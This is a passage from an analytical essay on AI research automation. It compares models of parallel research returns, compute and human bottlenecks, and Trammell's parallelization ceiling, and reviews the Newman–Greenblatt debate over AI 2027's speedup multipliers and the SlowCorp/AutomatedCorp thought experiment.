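If λ is 0.4, having fifty times as many researchers multiplies effective research effort by 50^0.4, or about 4.8. Having a million times as many multiplies it by about 250. Returns diminish so steeply that even doubling the effort takes 5.7 times as many researchers. But effort has no upper limit under the formula, so enough researchers could reach any speed.

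In a dependency graph, by contrast, speedup can never exceed work divided by span. The program in the first section has 2,800 days of work and a span of 28 days, so no team can finish it more than 100 times as fast as a single worker.

| Workers | Effort if λ = 0.4 | Effort if λ = 0.75 | Guaranteed speedup in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 19 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 178 | 91 |
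| 1,000,000 | 251 | 31,600 | just under 100 |

For this program, an exponent of 0.4 greatly underestimates the gain from ten workers and overestimates the gain from a million, and no single exponent fits both. Comparing one worker with ten would give an estimate of λ close to 1, while comparing a thousand workers with a million would give an estimate close to 0.

The exponent λ also combines losses from duplicated discoveries, coordination, and waiting for other researchers' results. AI researchers might change each of these losses by a different amount. Copies of one system can share code and notes immediately, which makes coordination easier, but they may also think alike and duplicate more work. Neither change makes an experiment finish sooner. A value of λ estimated from human researchers could therefore be too high or too low for AI systems.

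This exponent should not be applied to thinking speed. One researcher who thinks fifty times as fast does fifty times as much thinking, with nobody to coordinate with, while fifty ordinary researchers would be worth only 4.8. In both cases, the researchers still have to wait for their experiments. A model that counts "effective researchers" without distinguishing faster researchers from additional ones obscures this difference.

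There is little evidence for particular values. The figure of 0.4 comes from an online discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a thought experiment about companies with different workforces. One participant chose it as "around the harshest penalty I've heard of" and tentatively traced it to studies of software engineering.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.75 for technology as a whole. It assumes that once AI systems do as much research as humans, the number of effective researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade. Technology then reaches about 50 times its starting level, which would otherwise take more than 300 years. The calculation draws on data from 1930 to 2015, when research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, or about 36-fold in total. The forecast applies the same exponent to a workforce that grows about ten-million-fold.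 A note to the calculation raises the worry that a fast-growing population of AI researchers would take the most divisible tasks first and find each further task harder to divide.

### Explosions on a fixed stock of computers

Forecasters have used Jones's formula to ask whether AI research could accelerate without any new hardware. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI systems do all the research. Doubling A lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so I grows in proportion to A. The formula then becomes

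growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β).

If the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, is above 1, every improvement makes the next one come sooner, and A reaches infinity in a finite time, which economists call a singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so this means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. If the ratio is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down.

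Some sceptics expect chip manufacturing to hold AI progress back. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson therefore asked whether better software alone could sustain the loop of AI improving AI. They considered two obstacles: the computing power that experiments need and the time it takes to train each new system.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the same formula but cautions that the simple version assumes only thinking drives software progress. If experiments also matter, and better software does not greatly reduce the resources they need, the formula overstates the case for an explosion.

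*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models growth when research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

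None of these models puts a ceiling on parallel research. A λ below 1 weakens the feedback, and can prevent an explosion if it falls below β, but each additional researcher still contributes something. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include both diminishing returns to parallel labour and a maximum efficiency that software can reach. This maximum limits the total amount of progress, unlike the span of a research program, which limits the rate of progress.

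### Bottlenecks in people and in computing power

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues do consider bottlenecks, and conclude that these leave the result standing if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The bottleneck in question is work that only humans can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for it. Let L be the number of human researchers, α the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and σ a number below 1 that measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With unlimited computing power for the AI systems, research capacity is at most

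L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Share of tasks automated | Greatest capacity if σ = 0.5, relative to humans alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no limit from human tasks |

Amdahl's law would give a limit of 10 when 90 percent of the tasks are automated. The limit here is 100 because all the humans move to the remaining tenth of the tasks, so each of those tasks has ten times its former staff. The formula assumes that ten times the staff do the task ten times as fast. If the remaining tasks are hard to divide among more people, as the hardest parts of research might be, the gain is closer to 10 than to 100.

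This ceiling rises as AI systems learn to do more tasks, and it disappears when they can do all of them. So a forecaster who expects full automation soon can reasonably treat the ceiling as temporary. But automating a task does not remove its dependencies on other tasks. If an AI system takes over the combined test in the six-step program, the test still has to wait for the three modifications.

Computing power is a separate bottleneck. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), research effort depends on both computing power and thinking. The model combines them with a standard formula in which σ now measures how well one can replace the other, and then raises the result to the power λ to allow for a "parallelization penalty". If σ is one half and computing power has weight f, multiplying the thinkers by n while the computers stay the same multiplies the combined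 input by

1 / (f + (1 − f)/n).

This is Amdahl's law, with computing power as the part that extra workers cannot speed up. Any σ below 1 imposes a similar ceiling, and an explosion on fixed hardware is then impossible unless ideas get easier to find as technology advances. If σ is 1 or more, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computers, and there is no ceiling.

The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, treats the number of coders and the supply of computers as separate limits. It raises the quantity of coding labor to a power below 1, because programming is hard to divide among many coders, and combines the result with computing power to get *experiment throughput*, roughly the rate at which a laboratory can carry out experiments. Coders and computers are poor substitutes in this formula, so if the supply of computers is fixed, adding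 coders can raise throughput only up to a limit. The model then multiplies throughput by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments that teach a lot, so a laboratory with better taste needs fewer experiments to make the same progress. The model does not track individual sequences of experiments, so a thousand simultaneous runs count the same as a thousand consecutive ones if throughput is equal.

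### Trammell's ceiling

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, proposes adding the missing ceiling to growth models. He notes that doubling every input in manufacturing doubles output, because a second factory can repeat what the first one does, whereas a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces only another copy of the same paper, which adds no value. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

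Standard growth models assume that enough researchers can produce any rate of progress at any moment. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests in parallel, but someone would have to develop it first.

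He calls tools like the simulator *parallelization technology*. Effective research input is then whichever is scarcer, the raw input or the technology needed to divide and coordinate it. If Z is the amount of input that current parallelization technology can absorb, Jones's formula becomes

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × min(I, Z)^λ.

Once I exceeds Z, adding researchers has no effect until Z rises. Trammell thinks Z has mostly exceeded I in the past, so a shortage of researchers was usually the more important constraint. Automation could reverse this by making I grow extremely fast.

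Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the explosion happens as in the standard model. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

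A numerical example reproduces all three. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so the returns to research are 2 and the standard model predicts an explosion. The number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, and Z grows as A^z. At the start, I and Z are equal, and software efficiency is tripling every year.

| Value of z | Growth rate once A is 10,000 times higher | Time until A becomes infinite in the model |
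|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 10 times the initial rate | 3.6 years |
| 0.75 | 3.2 times the initial rate | 7.3 years |
| 0.5 | the same as the initial rate | never |

With z below 0.5, progress would slow down. All these cases have the same λ and β, so a forecaster who knew both exactly could still be wrong about whether an explosion would happen. Evidence about the returns to research can still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs. As Trammell points out, if software efficiency has historically grown more slowly than research inputs, there is no such explosion with or without the ceiling. If it has grown faster, whether an explosion happens also depends on z.

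Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a ceiling. First, experiments have what he calls serial depth, because some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More computers allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Second, researchers cannot avoid this sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

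The other reason is coordination. A million researchers need a million useful plans that don't repeat one another, and they have to learn from each other's results. Trammell thinks that AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything an existing one knows. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore produce a large one-time jump in Z. He cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents, as an existing example of parallelization technology. But Z would still be finite after the jump, and raising it further is itself a research problem.

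The argument for some ceiling is strong, because the span law implies one for any program with dependent steps. The ceiling's height is much less certain. If today's technology could usefully absorb a billion AI researchers, the ceiling would hardly matter for the next few years. Taking the lesser of two quantities makes the limit more abrupt than it would be in practice. In the program with a parallelism of 100, that rule gives a hundred workers a speedup of 100, while the scheduling bound guarantees only 50.

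Serial depth and coordination also need different remedies, but a single Z does not distinguish between them. Better software for managing agents would not speed up a slow training run, while faster thinking would shorten the mental part of every serial chain without adding anyone to coordinate. Trammell mentions several ways automation could speed up research besides adding researchers, including better research taste and more varied ways of thinking. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said his work showed that constraints on parallel research could delay a singularity "or even prevent" it. Trammell himself concludes, more mildly, that these constraints will not necessarily do either but help to determine whether and when an explosion occurs.

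### Human judgment as the serial part

Trammell's ceiling applies even when no humans are involved. The model in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, introduced earlier, puts the limit in human judgment on new problems. For a task of E decisions, Liang writes total human effort as

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E.

Here ν is the fraction of decisions that are novel, and the other terms are the human effort per decision spent checking the work, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. Better AI systems shrink the bracket, but human effort stays proportional to E unless the bracket falls to zero.

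Several people can share this effort, so Liang adds a model of teams. If W is the human work and k is the coordination cost per team member, a team of n people takes

W/n + k × n

units of time. The best team size is √(W/k). In Liang's example without AI, W is 5,000 and k is 0.5, so the best team has 100 people and takes 100 units. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, W falls to 500, but k rises to 1.5 because everyone has more of their colleagues' output to integrate. The best team now has about 18 people and takes 55 units. If all 100 people stayed, they would need 155 units and finish later than they did without AI. Extra workers can never do this kind of harm in Jones's formula, whatever the value of λ.

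Liang's simulations only illustrate these assumptions. Across tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, with 50 trials of each size, human effort grew as E raised to a power between 0.999 and 1.004. The power had to be about 1 because the program labelled each decision as novel with a fixed probability and added a fixed amount of human effort for each novel one. The numbers in the team example were also chosen rather than measured.

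The same applies to Liang's estimate for science as a whole. If 90 percent of scientific labor is routine and 10 percent is a serial chain of insights, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of ten, which would compress a century of biology into a decade. If the serial share were 5 percent, the limit would be a factor of twenty. Liang also expects the bottleneck to weaken if AI systems learn during a task. If the novel fraction were inversely proportional to the time already spent on the task, the effort of specifying what people want would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang argues that if AI systems could produce the insights themselves, extra copies would not help, but thinking a hundred times faster could compress a year of serial insight into a few days.

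### Parameters that nobody has measured

Researchers often estimate returns to research by comparing how fast technology and research inputs have grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the reasoning. If technology grows at a constant rate, the effect of the growing workforce must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of ideas. In Jones's formula this means that λ times the growth rate of inputs equals β times the growth rate of technology, so

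growth rate of technology / growth rate of inputs = λ/β.

Steady growth therefore reveals only the ratio λ/β. If software efficiency has grown twice as fast as research inputs, λ = 0.4 with β = 0.2 fits as well as λ = 0.8 with β = 0.4. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose fifty-fold, research would at first speed up by a factor of 4.8 with λ = 0.4 and by a factor of 23 with λ = 0.8. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the ratio as a reasonable benchmark, because algorithms have improved fairly steadily, but does not expect it to hold if self-improving AI systems push growth off its steady path.

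The research input is also hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* averages the growth rates of human labor, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems, weighted by how much laboratories spend on each. This is sensible for small changes in the present mix, but it doesn't show what happens when the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the supply of experiments stays almost the same.

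For AI research, nobody has established how λ changes as the workforce grows, or how quickly parallelization technology raises the ceiling. Liang's novel fraction is also unmeasured, and the simulations assume values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Trammell suggests measuring how much progress increasingly large groups of AI agents make on one research problem in a fixed period. The fixed period is important because a group that makes more progress also uses up more of the easy improvements, and a long experiment would mix λ with β again.

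## Thought experiments about slower and faster research companies

No laboratory has ever gained fifty times as many researchers overnight, or researchers who think fifty times as fast, so people who forecast AI progress often argue from imagined cases. In one such debate, in April and May 2025, Steve Newman, who writes about AI on the blog *Second Thoughts*, objected that the scenario *AI 2027* could come true only if AI research were largely exempt from Amdahl's law. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered him, and a few weeks later published a comparison of three fictional companies to support the case for large speedups.

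### The speedups in AI 2027

The scenario uses a *progress multiplier* to measure the effect of AI on research. The multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates it for four imagined systems, assuming that the computing power for training stays fixed.

| System | Progress multiplier | Median time to reach the next system without AI help |
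|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the company's best coder, but 30 times faster and with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no time at all) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the whole job of the best researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years |
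| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | |

Getting from the first system to the last would take more than a century without AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast was that it would take about one year with AI help, though the margins of error were very wide.

A multiplier of 25 means doing a year's research in about two weeks. At 250 it takes a day and a half, and at 2,000 less than four and a half hours. A month-long experiment doesn't fit into any of these periods, so the higher multipliers require much shorter experiments or far fewer of them in sequence.

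Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the figure of 5 by supposing that coding becomes about 100 times faster while other parts of research, such as waiting for experiments and discussing the results, speed up very little. They expected the largest gain to come from finishing the most important chain of experiments sooner. A laboratory normally divides its computers among several teams, because any one team would leave them idle while it wrote code. Giving the best team all the computers instead of a fifth might make it only 1.5 times as fast. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished and go about five times as fast. They estimated that this would speed up research as a whole by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They then included gains from smaller, less wasteful and more elaborate experiments, made a deduction because copies of one system share the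 same blind spots, and rounded the resulting 5.8 down to 5.

For the superhuman AI researcher, they estimated the effects of speed and numbers separately. Making every researcher thirty times faster gives a factor of only 7, because each researcher then has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thinking. Having thirty times as many researchers gives a further factor of 3, which corresponds to a parallelization exponent of 0.32. Raising everyone to the level of the best adds a factor of 2.5, and the lack of variety among copies roughly halves the total, to about 25. They based these figures largely on informal surveys and their own guesses. When they instead listed every way such a system could help and multiplied the effects, they got 417, which they rejected as too high. They had used the same method for the superhuman coder, so the figure of 5 is somewhat suspect too.

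The two highest multipliers are extrapolated from differences between human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey suggested that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its staff chose experiments as well as its best researcher rather than its median one. They assumed that a superintelligent AI researcher would be two such steps ahead of the best human, or a factor of about 10, and that superintelligence would add another factor of 8.

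### Newman's two hundred activities

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman argued that speedups of this size require nearly every part of the work to get faster. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, build tests for their models, manage training runs and check for safety problems. Newman expected this list to grow as models became more complex. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others.

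He gave an example in the comments. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI systems are vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but hardly help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast.

The example favors the forecast because it gives the ten difficult activities the smallest possible share of the work. If all 200 activities were the same size, the ten would make up 5 percent of the work and the limit would be 20. For a multiplier of 2,000, at most 0.05 percent of the work can stay at human speed, which is half of one of the smallest activities. Newman called this "pricing to perfection".

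One commenter thought Amdahl's law could also favour AI systems. If 199 activities take people a year each and one takes a century, a system that is half as good as people at the 199 but a hundred times better at the slow one could finish in two years instead of a hundred. This is logically possible, since different chains of activities could limit human researchers and AI systems. But Newman asked which activity in AI research was supposed to be such a bottleneck, and nobody in the discussion named one.

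Another commenter listed physical jobs that faster thinking would not remove, such as laying network cables, checking servers and replacing chips that fail during a training run. A technician's visit adds waiting time to a chain of steps, just as the run itself does.

### Better choices instead of more runs

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already replied to a simpler version of the objection. They imagined an AI system that is far better than people at choosing experiments but doesn't help carry them out. Progress can more than double if the system chooses much more informative experiments, even when carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to 2.

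Amdahl's law limits how much faster researchers can get through a fixed set of experiments. But if each experiment contributes three times as much, progress triples even if the number of experiments stays the same.

Choosing experiments better helps more when researchers are further from choosing perfectly. In the search for a faulty change among a million, someone who tries the versions in order needs about half a million tests on average, while someone who always tests the middle of the remaining versions needs 20. Researchers who already use the second method can improve on it only if they have other information, such as which changes look suspicious in the code. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, a researcher who never chose a failure would get ten times as many improvements from the same number of runs. A larger gain would require the improvements themselves to be bigger.

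Newman doubted that a system would become good at choosing experiments until long after it could carry them out. He also argued that good choices cannot compensate for every slow activity, because overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each activity. Lifland disagreed about the timing and pointed to early signs that judgment about which experiments to run can be automated.

This judgment may depend on experience. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* thought that an AI system could get better at choosing experiments by seeing many more of them, learning more from each one, or deliberating for a very long time from weak judgment. He expected sharply diminishing returns from the last method. If AI systems must see many new results first, their judgment can improve only as fast as experiments finish. They might avoid some of this delay by studying records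 of past research.

In a later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman worked out how AI systems could speed up research 2,500-fold, slightly more than the figure in the forecast. They could choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid mistakes that would have ruined half the experiments, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment. These factors multiply to 2,500, though he thought achieving any one of them would be remarkable. The last factor also might not shorten the chain, because an experiment that uses fewer chips may take just as long.

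### What Greenblatt's answers settled

One of Greenblatt's two answers to the example of the 200 activities was that Newman had misunderstood the forecast's milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to be at least as good as people at whatever would otherwise hold the research back, so it cannot be useless at ten essential activities. Greenblatt thought such a system would probably need to match the best human experts at practically everything except vision.

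He also answered that even if AI systems are only as good as people at the ten activities, and extra copies cannot share the work, each copy still does them thirty times as fast, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. Newman replied that many very fast researchers might be worth little if they choose bad experiments. Greenblatt agreed that this could be true of a weaker system, but said that a system with that flaw would not meet the definition.

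He also asked Newman to consider pure mathematics, on the assumption that it needs no computing power. If there were a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster, he expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster. Mathematics also involves many different activities, so the number of activities alone cannot limit the speedup. Greenblatt concluded that any limit after full automation had to come from something other than the researchers' thinking, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

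Newman accepted that his argument depended on misreading "AI researcher" as covering only what people with that job title do, and he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But a broader definition makes a milestone harder to reach, so he thought the forecast might underestimate how long that would take. He was also still unsure whether such speedups were possible with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, data and human expertise. Greenblatt himself thought the multipliers in *AI 2027* were too high, but also that the estimates of how long people would need without AI help were somewhat too long.

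The original objection still applies to systems that automate only part of the work, as *When Decades Become Days* argues about the superhuman coder. Automating 80 percent of the work would give a speedup of 5 only if the automated part took no time, so in practice that speedup requires automating considerably more or choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group has since moved closer to Newman's view on this point. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), their newer model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because they expect smaller speedups before then.

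### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, May 2025) describes three companies with the same total computing power but very different staff. Greenblatt did most of the writing, and the estimates are his. His thought experiment starts after full automation, so the argument about unautomated activities does not apply to it.

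| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median of a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading companies after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

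(The H100 is a chip that AI companies use to train and run their models.)

NormalCorp represents a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has replaced its staff with AI systems that think fifty times as fast, and so do fifty years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp is a company whose staff think fifty times as slowly as NormalCorp's and do only a week's work in a year. In total, SlowCorp has about 15 researcher-years of labor, NormalCorp 4,000 and AutomatedCorp 10 million.

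Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. He argued that the improvement from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should be at least as large, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess was about twenty times. One commenter preferred ten times, because a thousand AI research groups might discover the same twenty insights fifty times over. Greenblatt thought a multiplier above twenty would probably produce at least three years of ordinary AI progress within a year.

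The comparison makes an allowance for crowding. From SlowCorp to NormalCorp the staff grows fivefold, and from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp it grows fiftyfold. Greenblatt treated these increases as equally valuable, which is roughly right if the parallelization exponent is 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger:

(4,000 / 800)^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and (200,000 / 4,000)^0.3 ≈ 3.2.

Lowering the exponent as the workforce grows makes sense, because no single exponent fits both small and large teams. The value of 0.3 is close to the 0.32 that *AI 2027* implies, but Lifland worked on both estimates, so the agreement is weak support. The argument depends mainly on speed, since AutomatedCorp's researchers would still think fifty times as fast if the extra copies contributed nothing.

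### Testing the symmetry

Greenblatt defended the symmetry by imagining aliens who have computers similar to ours but think fifty times slower than people, and whose researchers are only as good as the median researcher at a leading AI company. For them, an ordinary human company would be a great improvement, much as AutomatedCorp would be for us. He argued that unless we know something particular about our own position, we should expect our next step up to be as valuable as theirs.

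The formula for chain time gives a different result, though neither Greenblatt nor his critics made this calculation. Suppose a chain of dependent steps takes 100 days, half spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, and the researchers cannot change the steps. If they think fifty times as slowly, the chain takes 2,550 days, or 25.5 times as long. If they think fifty times as fast, it takes 51 days, so the work is only 1.96 times as fast.

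| Share of the chain spent thinking | Thinking 50 times slower: how many times slower the program is | Thinking 50 times faster: how many times faster the program is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 25.5 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 45.1 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 33.6 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 |

Faster thinking can save only the time that people now spend thinking, while slower thinking can delay a project almost without limit. A tenfold slowdown, Greenblatt's guess for SlowCorp, requires thinking to take up 18 percent of the chain. With that share, thinking fifty times as fast would speed the program up by a factor of 1.22. For a tenfold speedup, thinking would have to take up 92 percent.

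The table isolates the effect of speed by keeping the plan fixed, but real researchers would change the plan. Slow thinkers would let their computers try many options automatically instead of deliberating over each one, while fast thinkers would look for shorter and more informative experiments. The calculation therefore overstates the harm from slow thinking and understates the benefit of fast thinking.

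In the growth models, σ measures how well thinking can replace computing power. Greenblatt's symmetry is exact when σ is 1. If the two also have equal weight, thinking fifty times faster makes research 7.1 times as fast, and thinking fifty times slower makes it 7.1 times as slow. When σ is below 1, the slowdown is larger than the speedup. The fixed chain corresponds to a σ of one half. Greenblatt's argument therefore depends on σ being close to 1.

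The slow aliens could also time their own work to judge whether faster thinking would help them. In the example with equal shares, they would spend 98 percent of the chain thinking, so they could correctly predict a large benefit. Human researchers would spend half the chain waiting and should expect a smaller one. Greenblatt allows for an exception of this kind, but he doubts that anyone can analyse the research process reliably enough without experiments that vary the labor. His doubt is partly justified, because aliens with plenty of computing power and little time to think might choose larger and slower experiments, and so also spend half the chain waiting. Researchers therefore can't tell from the share of time they now spend waiting how much of it faster thinkers could avoid.

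### Waiting disappears from the comparison

Taken literally, the table of companies gives AutomatedCorp fifty years to run one experiment after another, while a real company with AI researchers would have only one year. Greenblatt asked readers to ignore this extra time, so AutomatedCorp can do a five-year training run on 50,000 chips only if the real company could finish the same run in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips. He also asked them to ignore SlowCorp's difficulty in fitting its runs into a week.

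This instruction is hard to follow, and much of the table's symmetry depends on what readers are supposed to ignore. A company with fifty years can run fifty times as many consecutive experiments as a company with one year, as long as its chips can handle them, while a company with one week can run only about a fiftieth as many. Readers who picture the three companies as described may therefore find a large speedup more plausible than they should.

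In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader replaced SlowCorp's week with 200 hours of work spread evenly over fifty years, on 200,000 chips. The staff have about as much thinking time in both versions, but the reader expected the fifty-year version to achieve much more, because using ten times as many chips does not usually make a training run ten times faster. Greenblatt then suggested imagining that all the companies have 10 million chips, but that SlowCorp's chips run fifty times faster than normal and AutomatedCorp's run fifty times slower. This version is closer to the real situation, but it also makes AutomatedCorp look less impressive, since its staff would wait more than four years for a training run that normally takes a month.

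### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Greenblatt considered the objection that companies already balance their spending on staff and computers. He compared AI research to growing wheat with land and water. A farmer with a hundred times less water would grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times more would hardly grow any extra. AI research may be similar, in which case SlowCorp would lose more than AutomatedCorp would gain.

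He replied that research has already worked with very different amounts of computing power. The amount available in 2025 was more than ten million times greater than when researchers built AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system, in 2012. If computing power were useful only in a fixed proportion to labor, progress should have stalled somewhere in that range. AutomatedCorp would have about 2,500 times less computing power per unit of thinking than NormalCorp, a much smaller change than the one since 2012. He added that companies cannot buy employees who think faster, so there is no reason to expect the present balance to be the best possible.

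One commenter objected that research might be limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. Those models have grown along with the supply of computers, so the number of such experiments may have changed little since 2012. The commenter doubted, for example, that researchers could have developed reasoning models through any number of experiments on models as small as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, because such models would not have been good enough to show whether the methods worked. Another commenter believed that companies usually test new methods at about a hundredth of the final scale or larger, but admitted having no inside knowledge.

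Greenblatt replied that some methods developed on small models, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, still work on large ones. He also suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, so it could run many experiments near that size. This might mean training the final model with about 1,000 times less computation, a gap he equated with a little over four years of progress in algorithms. That would be worth it if research at the smaller scale went fast enough.

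The seven orders of magnitude are evidence that labor and computing power can combine in many proportions, but they are weaker evidence about waiting times. If laboratories used their extra computers to train larger models rather than to finish runs sooner, the time between starting an experiment and learning its result may have changed far less than the amount of computation. The change also happened gradually, whereas SlowCorp, as a third commenter pointed out, would have 625,000 chips for each researcher and no established way of using them. In a world that had always had such slow researchers, training runs might use many more chips and finish within a day, and companies would have automated much of the routine testing. SlowCorp would then do better than Greenblatt supposed, which weakens the evidence for a large speedup at AutomatedCorp. The commenter could not say by how much, because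 such a world is hard to imagine.

Greenblatt's argument for substitution is that AI systems could make much better use of each experiment. In his exchange with Newman, he guessed that the best employees of an AI company use computing power ten times as well as the median employee, and that a system two such steps above the best employees would use it a hundred times as well as they do. This estimate depends heavily on the size of the first step. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey figure of 3.25 for the choice of experiments, two steps give a factor of about 10 instead of 100.

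### Deep and wide programs

Another commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* thought people were arguing from different pictures of research, with some imagining a deep, narrow graph in which extra labor makes almost no difference and others imagining a wide one with ways around every slow step. The commenter proposed building simple models of both. Greenblatt doubted that the models would add much beyond what can be learned from how parallel AI research is now and what economists usually find.

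The simple model below, which is not from the discussion, shows what follows from each picture but not which picture is right. Both programs consist of 720,000 steps, and each step takes a researcher one day to design and a computer one day to run. The deep program has 4,000 separate chains of 180 steps, and the wide one has 40,000 chains of 18. Researchers can work on another chain while an experiment runs, and there are always enough computers.

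| Staff | Deep program (days) | Wide program (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 people who think 50 times slower | 45,001 | 45,001 |
| 4,000 people | 360 | 181 |
| 200,000 people | 360 | 36 |
| 4,000 researchers who think 50 times faster | 184 | 18.5 |
| 200,000 researchers who think 50 times faster | 184 | 18.4 |

Having fifty times as many people doesn't speed up the deep program, but it makes the wide one five times as fast. Thinking fifty times as fast speeds up the deep program by a factor of about 2 and the wide one by about 10, and adding copies of the fast thinkers then achieves almost nothing. SlowCorp takes 125 times as long as the normal company to finish the deep program and 249 times as long to finish the wide one. Since SlowCorp would do badly at both, being confident that it would do badly doesn't help us decide which program AI research resembles. How well AutomatedCorp would do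 depends on which one it resembles.

The assumption of enough computers conflicts with Greenblatt's comparison, in which AutomatedCorp has no more computing power than NormalCorp. In the wide program, the normal company runs about 4,000 experiments at a time, while the fast one needs to run up to 40,000. If the computers can run only 4,000 at a time, the wide program takes 180 days regardless of how fast the researchers think. The deep program still takes 184 days, because its 4,000 people had left the computers idle every other day.

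If NormalCorp already keeps its computers busy, AutomatedCorp must get twenty times as much out of each hour of computing to progress twenty times as fast. AutomatedCorp would have about 2,500 times as much thinking to put into each experiment. Greenblatt expects the extra thinking to help a great deal, but one commenter tentatively expected steeply diminishing returns to thinking longer about an experiment.

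Greenblatt challenged anyone who expects SlowCorp to be crippled and AutomatedCorp to gain little to explain how both can be true. Both can be true if the chain of dependent steps in research includes a lot of waiting, so the thought experiment cannot establish a speedup of 10 or 20 by itself. Sceptics still have to give a specific reason why faster and better researchers could not learn much more from the same computers. That reason has to come from evidence about real research, including how long experiments take and how much more people or AI systems learn from them when they have longer to think.

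## What AI researchers estimate, and estimates built task by task

Researchers who train AI models know how long their own projects took and what delayed them. Their estimates of what much faster colleagues could do are still guesses, but they are about real projects, including the time spent waiting.

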